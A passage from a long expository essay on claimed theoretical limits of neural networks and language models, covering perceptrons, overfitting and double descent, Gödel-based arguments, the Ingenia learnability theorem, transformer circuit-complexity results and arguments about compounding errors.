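Backpropagation came without the kind of guarantee that Minsky and Papert had hoped someone might find, and it can settle on weights that are not the best available. Mathematicians have since proved that similar methods reach the best weights, or nearly, in certain very large networks. But Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) report in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that deep networks often succeed even where the conditions of these proofs do not hold. Minsky and Papert were right that the learning theorem would not simply carry over, but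 they expected too little from networks without such a theorem.

O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the sentence about sterility "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was a bad guess, since today's language models are many-layered networks trained by backpropagation. But the two men had called it an intuition and asked others to test it. The people who later cited the book as a proof left out that qualification.

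### How far the book caused the loss of funding

Olazaran's interviews with many of the people involved suggest that neural network research was already declining before *Perceptrons* was published. The book is usually said to have ended the research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

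By 1969 most of the researchers who could have answered the book had left the field. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, was applying his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped working on neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and had moved to robotics within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons but could not get the money for a large machine. His main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff worked at the time. Denicoff recalled grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out.

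Funding growth also slowed sharply across American science from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required defence-funded research to have a direct military use. A colleague at Cornell blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants. Rosenblatt, the field's best-known advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971.

The dates do not entirely absolve Minsky and Papert, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. They had also said that they were partly trying to stop funding and effort from being wasted on misleading applications of the method. Olazaran treats the book as the last push in a crisis that was already serious, which fits the testimony better than the usual story. The book probably had more effect afterwards, by keeping people away from the field. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the period,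 complained of its dampening effect on everyone who stayed.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that the rise of symbolic AI led to the belief that the approach had to be abandoned, and that this belief gave symbolic AI legitimacy. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the standard history as a fairy tale in which he had been given a part. He complained the same year that the AI community had used the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, even though more than half of it reported what perceptrons could do.

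### Why statisticians expected large networks to fail

Once people could train networks of many layers, they could also build networks with far more parameters than training examples. Statisticians had good reason to distrust such models. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every measured point, errors included, and still be badly wrong between the points, a problem called overfitting. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warned in their standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, that a model with no training error is overfitted and will typically do poorly on new data.

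Learning theory gave this worry a mathematical form. Training error is the share of the training examples that a rule gets wrong, and test error is the share it would get wrong among new examples from the same source. For a rule chosen in advance, the two are usually close, for the same reason that a large random poll is usually close to the true figure. But training selects a rule because it did well on the examples, and among many rules a few will do well by luck. If there are N possible rules and n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the rules satisfies

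test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

With a million rules, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.013, so whichever rule training selects has a test error at most 1.3 percentage points above its training error.

If each parameter of a neural network is stored in 32 bits, it can take up to 2³² values, so N can be up to 2³²ᴾ for a network with P parameters. With 50,000 examples, the last term passes 100% at about 4,500 parameters. At 1.65 million parameters, the formula guarantees only that the test error is at most about 1,900%, which is true of any network, however bad.

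More refined bounds use a measure of capacity instead of the number of rules. The best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples to which the available rules can give every possible combination of yes and no labels. These bounds also give no useful guarantee when the capacity is about as large as the number of training examples.

A bound of 1,900% is only an upper limit on the error, so the network may still do well. One of the "no free lunch" theorems gives a negative result about any method that learns yes-or-no labels from examples of fewer than half of the possible inputs. For each such method, there is a source of examples that some rule could label perfectly, but on which the method has at least a one in seven chance of getting an eighth or more of new cases wrong. This is a worst-case result, and the sources on which a method fails may be as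 patternless as coin tosses. It does not apply to photographs of cats and aeroplanes unless their labels are patternless too.

Some people had noticed that the worry about overfitting did not match practice. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with so many parameters do not overfit, one of several questions he thought theory should answer.

### The random-label experiment

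Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, made the conflict hard to ignore. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with one chosen at random. A photograph of a cat might now have the label "lorry", so learning these labels could not help a network classify a new picture. They trained the same networks in the same way as before.

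One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels perfectly. It was right on 9.8% of the test photographs, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted the training set perfectly, but it was right on 85.8% of the test photographs. Adding the usual precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, raised that only to 89.1%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Fitting random labels took only modestly longer than fitting the true ones.

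So a network can have enough capacity to memorise its training set and still generalise well when there is something to learn. The experiment also shows that the network's size, the number of examples and the training error cannot by themselves explain good generalisation. All three were the same in both runs, so any guarantee that depends only on them must allow for the error of about 90% seen with random labels, and cannot account for the 14% error with the true ones. The difference must come from the data, the training procedure or the particular weights that training found.

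### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, measured how test error changes as a model grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data. In one experiment they trained networks of increasing size on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at around 40,000 parameters, the number of images multiplied by the ten possible digits, where the network could only just fit the training data. With more parameters it fell again. They found the same pattern, which they called double descent, in several other kinds of model.

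Lavie and colleagues explain the second fall with a simple example that can be analysed fully. The task is to recover a smooth curve from n noisy measurements by adding together p polynomials of increasing degree. When p is well below n, there is one best fit, and it smooths out much of the noise. When p equals n, exactly one combination passes through every measurement, and it has to swing wildly. When p is greater than n, infinitely many combinations do, so the result depends on which one the training method reaches. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections, reaches the one with the smallest coefficients if it starts from zero. In the polynomials' standard form, those of high degree need larger coefficients to have the same effect. The fitted curve therefore gets its overall shape from the low-degree polynomials and uses the high-degree ones sparingly,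 to bend through the noise.

This built-in preference among patterns that fit equally well is called an inductive bias. It takes the place of a limit on the number of parameters, but it has to suit the task. Lavie and colleagues also describe catastrophic overfitting, in which a model fits every training example but is wrong everywhere else, as happens at the peak.

### What theory explains now

For linear regression, the fitting of weighted sums like the one above, mathematicians have proved when a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. The conditions concern how the data's variation is spread across its dimensions. Related proofs cover some other simple models, and much of the analysis carries over to extremely wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. The features of networks in practical use often do change, and the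 theory for these networks is much less complete. Lavie and colleagues still treat the idea that their training favours simple solutions as a hypothesis. Statisticians have meanwhile become less worried about size itself. Maleki, Sen and colleagues conclude in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) that a large number of dimensions is rarely the fundamental obstacle if the data have structure that a method can use.

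Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory can account for these results if people stop measuring complexity by counting parameters. A penalty that is small for simple rules and large for complicated ones can replace ln N in the bound above, as long as the penalties are fixed before training. If the trained network compresses to 1,000 bytes, then with 50,000 examples its test error is at most 24 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it started with. This makes good performance less mysterious, but nobody can tell how far a network compresses until it has been trained. The bound also does not explain why training so often finds a compressible network.

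Today's language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters, so the classical worry applies to them less directly than to the image networks of 2017. Researchers used measurements to find the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size and training data, and theorists are still working out why these laws hold.

### What the evidence could support

Minsky and Papert's theorems establish what a perceptron of limited order can do. They would be true whether or not anyone could train a network of many layers, so they aren't evidence either way about whether that is possible. Extending their conclusion to such networks required a new proof. Theorists have since found some proofs for transformers, the networks behind current language models, but these results also apply only to the specific machines and tasks they cover.

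For large networks, there was no theorem to extend. Learning theory could not guarantee that they would generalise, and people took the missing guarantee as a sign that they would not. The random-label experiment shows that this was weak evidence, because the guarantee was missing both when the network generalised and when it did not. Experience with smaller models was better evidence, since they do overfit as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. But that pattern did not extend to models with far more parameters than examples, which few people had measured systematically.

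The empty bound did justify refusing to promise, from the training error alone, that a large network would work on new data. To support such a promise, researchers test the finished network on examples they kept out of training. Because the rule was not chosen to fit those examples, N in the formula is 1. With the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 and the same δ of 0.05, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, however many parameters the network has.

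## Two claimed proofs that machines cannot match human thought

The theorems about perceptrons covered one kind of machine, and people wrongly applied them to others. Two later arguments are meant to cover far more. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no machine can equal the human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas and Penrose deny that a digital computer could, even in principle, have all the abilities of a human mathematician. The other argument, from 2024, is that even if human thought is computation, no one could feasibly reproduce it by machine learning. Both arguments start from sound mathematics, but there are problems with how they apply it to people.

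### Gödel's theorem and the argument from it

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof, stated so precisely that a computer can check any proof in it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what a system proves. Gödel used this to construct, for such a system F, a statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, it would also prove that this proof exists, and so would prove the negation of G. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

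Lucas and Penrose apply this to a mathematician. Suppose a computer could reproduce everything the mathematician can prove in arithmetic. The argument then runs:

1. The statements that the mathematician can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, G is true and F does not prove it.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning, and so can prove G.
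5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Since F could be any system, no computer can do everything the mathematician can. The argument still has supporters. The essay *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites it as a reason to think mathematical insight goes beyond computation.

The main objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning proves only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, but step 2 assumes only that F is consistent, not that the mathematician knows it. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's article appeared. F would describe everything in the mathematician's head that bears on arithmetic, including habits the mathematician has never noticed, and nobody could read through it and see that it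 is consistent. Good mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they were contradictory.

Lucas answered that his opponent must name a particular machine and affirm that it is consistent, and that he can then assert that machine's G. But someone can believe that the mind is a machine without knowing which machine it is. Another critic, C. H. Whiteley, offered a sentence stating that Lucas cannot consistently assert that same sentence. Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but this does not make Lucas's mind inferior to theirs.

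In 1994 Penrose tried a version in which the mathematician supposes "I am F" and is convinced that their own reasoning never leads to a falsehood. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this conviction leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Gödel had been more careful in a 1951 lecture, where he concluded that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it.

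### Penrose's missing physics

If Penrose is right, something happens in the brain that no computer can simulate. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be a computational process in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. Penrose finds no such process in established physics, so he looks for it in a still undeveloped theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity.

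In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two positions until a measurement finds it in one of them. Penrose conjectures that gravity brings such combinations to an end without any measurement, after a time of roughly

t ≈ ħ ÷ E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of matter. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the brain exploits this effect in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

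The formula gives only a time, so Penrose must also suppose that the outcome depends on something no computer could calculate, that nerve cells preserve the quantum states for long enough, and that all this somehow lets people recognise mathematical truths. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that such states in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short to affect a nerve cell, though Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions.

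Physicists would lack a theory of quantum gravity whether or not the mind is computable, so the lack of one is not evidence that the theory would contain anything uncomputable. Penrose expects something uncomputable mainly because of the Gödel argument, and if that argument fails, his proposal has little support. Even if he is right about the physics, his proposal would rule out only digital computers, because he accepts that engineers might one day build a different device that uses the same effect.

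### What machine proofs bear on

Mathematicians have recently used AI to prove famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Lucas and Penrose never denied that a computer could find a proof from accepted axioms, so these results do not refute them. Such a proof has a finite length, so a program that tried every string of symbols, shortest first, would eventually reach it. The search is not feasible, however, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols.

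The recent proofs do count against the more common belief that finding a difficult proof takes an insight no program can have. One source of difficulty is choosing the property to use in induction, the rule that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that for many statements no method can tell in advance how complicated that property may need to be, which leaves programs no better off than people. It added that mathematicians find the right property without brute search and that programs could not yet do the same. The results of 2026 make that claim about programs much harder to maintain.

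Evidence for Lucas and Penrose would have to show that people have an ability no computer has. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A person who could do this would have such an ability, but nobody has shown that people can.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that training a program on human data cannot produce human-like thought in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free examples of human behaviour, may use any learning method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the problem is too hard for Ingenia even under these conditions, it must be too hard for real engineers, whose data come mostly from the internet.

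They call the problem AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is another string of bits. Of the set B of all behaviours, the subset Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as time allows from a distribution D, and must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

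The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would qualify, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. Ingenia need not succeed every time, only with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as each is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. For example, if a quarter of all behaviours would qualify, n is 1,000 and d is 2, a program whose behaviour qualifies 25.0001% of the time is good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirement this weak on purpose, because a proof that nobody can meet it would be stronger.

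They then argue that the problem is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in time that grows only polynomially with n, such as n³. When n rises from 10 to 100, n³ rises from a thousand to a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰.

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance is a string of n bits labelled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label, or no program of that length does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The solver knows that one of these is true and has to work out which. "Appreciably better" means a success rate above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 1,000 and c is ½, this threshold exceeds one half by about one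 in three billion.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. That belief is unproved, and it is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP because the methods may make random choices.

Now suppose that a method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance problem could then proceed as follows:

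1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. Chance is now ½.
2. Run M on some samples to obtain a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

When a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of finding a program that beats coin-tossing, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. When no program of the permitted length beats coin-tossing, M cannot find one. So the answer is almost always right. Detecting a margin of one in a million takes about a trillion samples, but when n is 1,000 that is only n⁴, so the time is still polynomial. This contradicts Hirahara's result, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist.

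They conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind or even one of its general capacities, such as language or reasoning. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say rigorous tests will expose them. In their view, building the capacities one at a time would not help, because an efficient way to make and join the parts would be an efficient way to make the whole.

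### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy objected to the proof in an article that first appeared in 2024 and that the same journal published in 2026. The weak point is step 1, which gives M whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. The proof assumes only that M can learn from human behaviour, so M's failure on distributions constructed to be hard does not contradict that assumption.

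On Guerzhoy's reading, van Rooij and colleagues have proved that, under the usual assumptions, a computer can easily generate examples of some functions that no such system can learn. With a good cipher, for instance, someone who has the key can easily compute the output, but someone without it can study any feasible number of examples and still do no better than guess the next one. Showing that human behaviour is like this takes a further argument, because a problem can be hard in general and easy in the cases that matter. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but if all the cities lie along one straight road, the driver can go to one end, then to the other, and then home.

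The proof uses no fact about people, so it would apply equally to photographs. If the situations are the pictures in ImageNet and the behaviours are their labels, then by the same steps no efficient method can learn to classify them appreciably better than chance, which is 0.1% for a thousand classes. Neural networks have classified most of ImageNet's test photographs correctly since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the problem may be solvable in practice when n is small, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for these networks, takes about 1.2 million bits.

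The low bar creates a similar difficulty with language. A program that picked each token at random from a list of 50,000 would match a human writer's choice once in 50,000 attempts. Trained language models match it thousands of times more often, on text they have not seen before. Matching a writer's tokens is only one kind of behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues count language among the capacities their result covers, and they write that today's systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Their evidence is that models do badly on rigorous tests of how human-like they are. Such results show that models differ from people, but a model can differ in many ways and still be far above chance.

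What a method can learn depends on its inductive bias. Gradient descent's preference for smooth curves helps with noisy measurements but would be useless for breaking a cipher, and no method suits every source of data. A proof that neural networks cannot learn human behaviour would need mathematical descriptions of both the networks' inductive bias and what counts as human-like, and neither exists. Restricting the proof to part of human behaviour would not help, because that part would also need a definition. People sometimes write in cipher, but a program that failed on every such message would lose very little of its overall score.

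The proof also depends on the length limit in step 1. It sets K equal to k, so M may not use a program longer than the one it is looking for. Real engineers can train a network far larger than the shortest program that would do the job. If M could use longer programs, one of them might beat chance even when no short program does, and the test in step 5 would no longer distinguish the two cases.

None of this proves that human-level thought is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that this does not follow from the premise that thinking is computation, and that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. On the first point, they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. But they require anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable to prove that an efficient method exists and that they have found it. The lack of such a proof leaves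 the question open unless there is a valid theorem that machines cannot match human thought. Engineers had no proof that backpropagation would work either, and evolution produced human minds without first solving the general problem.

In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion for psychologists, writing that the sun would die out before anyone created human-level AI through machine learning. They treated the theorem as established and did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They also argued that nobody has a tractable account of general capacities such as reasoning and planning, and that there is no good reason to expect one from machine learning. They may well be right that nobody has such an account, but this is weak evidence about what engineers can build, since engineers have usually built working AI systems without one.

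They make a better case that AI models may not explain the mind. Radboud University reports that they compare these models to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. A model that predicted human behaviour perfectly might likewise reveal little about how people think, because it could produce the same predictions in a different way. This would be true even if a machine matched people at every task, so the argument does not depend on the theorem.

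### Guerzhoy's five kinds of argument

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim.

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce it | The Gödel argument |
| Complexity | Computers can produce it only in an impractical amount of time | Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Learnability | Language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
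| Representation | No setting of a language model's parameters would produce it | The comparison with "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Producing it is not a matter of computation at all | The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning |

The frame problem is the problem of working out which of many beliefs are relevant when something changes. Its general form is intractable, but people do not always solve it either, so Guerzhoy reads Fodor as arguing only that human-level language *may* be intractable.

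Many of the arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something stronger. Yann LeCun, for example, holds that human-level language requires a world model, an internal representation of how things behave, and that language models lack one. Mathematicians have proved that sufficiently large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could probably represent a world model. Whether it can learn one from text is still disputed, and nobody has proved that it cannot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that such systems cannot reason about the effects of interventions depends on the same question.

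Guerzhoy suspects that many of these claims come from intuitions about simpler programs. An n-gram model, for example, chooses each word by counting which words have followed the previous few in its training text. It cannot add two arbitrarily long numbers, because it uses only a fixed number of previous words. Guerzhoy thinks the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, compares language models to programs like this. The comparison is arguably fair early in a language model's training and becomes less so as training continues.

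In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. This claim failed the same year, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do simple sums. Guerzhoy says this could be because scaling had not yet reached its limits, or because a model can learn something like a world model from text. GPT-3's success does not refute Bender and Koller's other claim, that training on text alone cannot in principle teach a model what words mean. That claim is about what understanding is, so correct answers would not settle it.

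Even the arguments that people can state mathematically are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not advanced enough to define the task or because the known theorems concern only the worst case. Guerzhoy thinks that if a system with human-level language ever appears, it will probably appear before anyone proves that it is possible.

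## Formal limits of language models and the argument from accumulating errors

Guerzhoy's table includes limits on representation, meaning tasks that no setting of a language model's parameters could perform. Theorists have proved some limits of this kind for transformers that must answer immediately, but language models can write many tokens before they answer.

### A fixed number of steps per token

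A transformer passes the numbers that represent each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates all positions in the text at the same time. For each position, it takes a weighted average of information from other positions, a process called attention, and then does a small separate calculation. A longer text therefore needs more arithmetic, but the number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token.

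Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits, which is enough to record a position in the text. Under this assumption, they proved that circuits from a class called TC⁰ can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have a fixed depth however long the input is, the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

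Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual proof method, which is to build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join the circuits together. Attention has to average n numbers, which takes majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has fixed depth. Majority gates can count, so TC⁰ circuits can compute parity, which perceptrons of limited order could not.

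Many other problems are probably out of reach, including solving a system of linear equations, deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence, and general planning. This result depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved this conjecture. If it is true, solving linear equations lies outside TC⁰, because it is among the hardest problems in P.

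Merrill and Sabharwal also pointed out that their negative results hold only once the input is large enough, and that a transformer might solve small cases easily. The results mostly concern exact solutions and do not apply if the model may read its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. This would be a weakness of scaling, because parallelism makes training at huge scale practical. But they allowed that the restriction might help learning instead.

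Experiments with small networks show the limit directly. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, gave transformers a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and asked for the final orientation. Networks that had to answer at once could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They failed on longer lists, even though training had shown them the correct orientation after every rotation.

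### What changes when the model writes out its steps

A language model adds each token it produces to its input and then runs again. If it writes intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer, each pass can use the results of earlier passes, so the number of operations it can do in sequence grows with the number of tokens it writes.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds. The table combines their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

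| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Few more, if any |
| About n | Any that need only a fixed number of memory states, such as tracking rotations |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |
| No limit | Any that a computer can solve |

To prove the result in the fourth row, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the tape's contents from these tokens. It adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there and what it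 wrote.

A transformer probably cannot solve linear equations in one pass, but it can if it writes enough steps. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that it can, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, for steps in a format close to ordinary written mathematics. Four layers are enough for linear equations and five for evaluating arithmetic expressions, however long the problem.

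These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. Their construction also uses a simplified form of attention. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost always right, while networks of up to five layers trained only on final answers mostly scored below 60%. A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

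The content of the steps matters, not just the extra computing time. On the rotation task, He and colleagues' networks were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations if they wrote down the orientation after each one. When the experimenters replaced these notes with filler, accuracy dropped to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Larger models use their notes too. Replacing the chain of thought of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, cut its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition by 82 percentage points. The theorem does not prove that the model needs its notes for these problems, because they are short.

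If a model can also run programs, it only has to write one that solves the equations, or call an existing one, and an ordinary computer does the sequential work. The one-pass theorem still applies to each token the model writes, but it does not cover what the model and the computer can do together.

### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025) claimed a much broader limit in *Hallucination Stations*. A transformer that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, does roughly N² × d operations, whatever the prompt asks for. One small Llama model, for example, does 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. They conclude that a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt of N tokens contains a task needing n³ steps or more, where n is less than N. They apply the same conclusion to agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions such as buying things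 or running software. Their proof of this theorem cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which guarantees that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

The paper's main mistake is to treat N² × d, the amount of computation in a single pass, as a limit on the whole response. A model makes about one pass for each token it writes, so the total has no fixed limit. The paper's first example, listing every string of k tokens, takes exponentially many steps, but the model would also make exponentially many passes, because the list itself is exponentially long.

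The numbers don't support the theorem even for a single pass. With n = 17, n³ is 4,913, and the Llama model did about 22 million times as many operations. Another of their examples is multiplying two n by n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. The two matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least 2n² tokens, and N² × d is at least 4n⁴ × d, which is more than n³ for every n. Having enough operations does not guarantee that a transformer can do them in the right order. Merrill and Sabharwal studied that limit, which needs a different proof. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't help either, because it shows only that some hard problems exist, not that any of these examples is one of them.

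Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents cannot check each other's work. They say that to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ others. Brute force would require that many comparisons, but a standard exact method that reuses the best partial routes needs only about 400 million steps (20² × 2²⁰). An agent that can run code could do this in seconds or minutes. Checking a route through a few hundred arbitrary cities may be difficult for an agent, but it would be equally difficult for any other program.

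They said that reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, "intuitively" do not escape the limit. One reason they gave was that each step still uses the same amount of computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that enough such steps can solve every problem in P. The other was that real models may not write enough tokens for a very complex task. This is correct, but the limit is the token budget, which developers can raise.

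### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun's objection to language models is about reliability. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing later can bring it back. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide, where LeCun states that the formula assumes independent errors and adds, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." In posts reproduced on the notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can make e smaller but says it cannot eliminate the problem. He thinks a solution would require models that do not generate text one token after another.

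If e is 1%, an answer of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. If the model checks each step and catches and corrects 99% of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.01%, and 1,000 steps succeed about 90% of the time. At 10,000 steps, success is back to about 37%. But a second check that is equally good and independent of the first would cut the error rate by another factor of 100. Each additional check of this kind multiplies the length a system can manage by 100, so the number of checks needed per step grows much more slowly than the length of the task. Real checks are less independent, because a model that made a mistake by misunderstanding the question will probably miss it on a second reading too.

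The formula assumes that errors are independent, but it doesn't need to. It gives an upper limit on the chance of success as long as the error rate never falls below some fixed e. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is always the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that all the earlier ones were right. If each of those chances is at most 1 − e, the product is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. The error rate can fall, though, if errors cluster. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate at the first step is 1%, but it completes about 50% of 1,000-step tasks, rather than the 0.004% the formula gives. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that error rates do sometimes fall within a sequence.

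It also cites the success of taking the most common of several answers as evidence that errors don't steadily compound. This evidence is weaker, because voting can work even if LeCun's formula is exactly right. If 37% of answers are correct and the wrong ones are scattered over many values, the correct answer will usually be the most common.

The other assumption is that a model cannot recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an output is from a reference answer and assumes that adding more text never brings the two closer. This assumption suits a task in which every symbol must match, but not a proof or a program, where the model can notice a mistake, go back and replace the faulty part.

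Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing the formula against a model with recovery. At each step, a system that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. In a long task, the chance of being on track at the end settles at

r ÷ (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, this is 91%, whether the task has 100 steps or a million. We have to measure a given system to know which model fits it.

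### Measurements of long tasks

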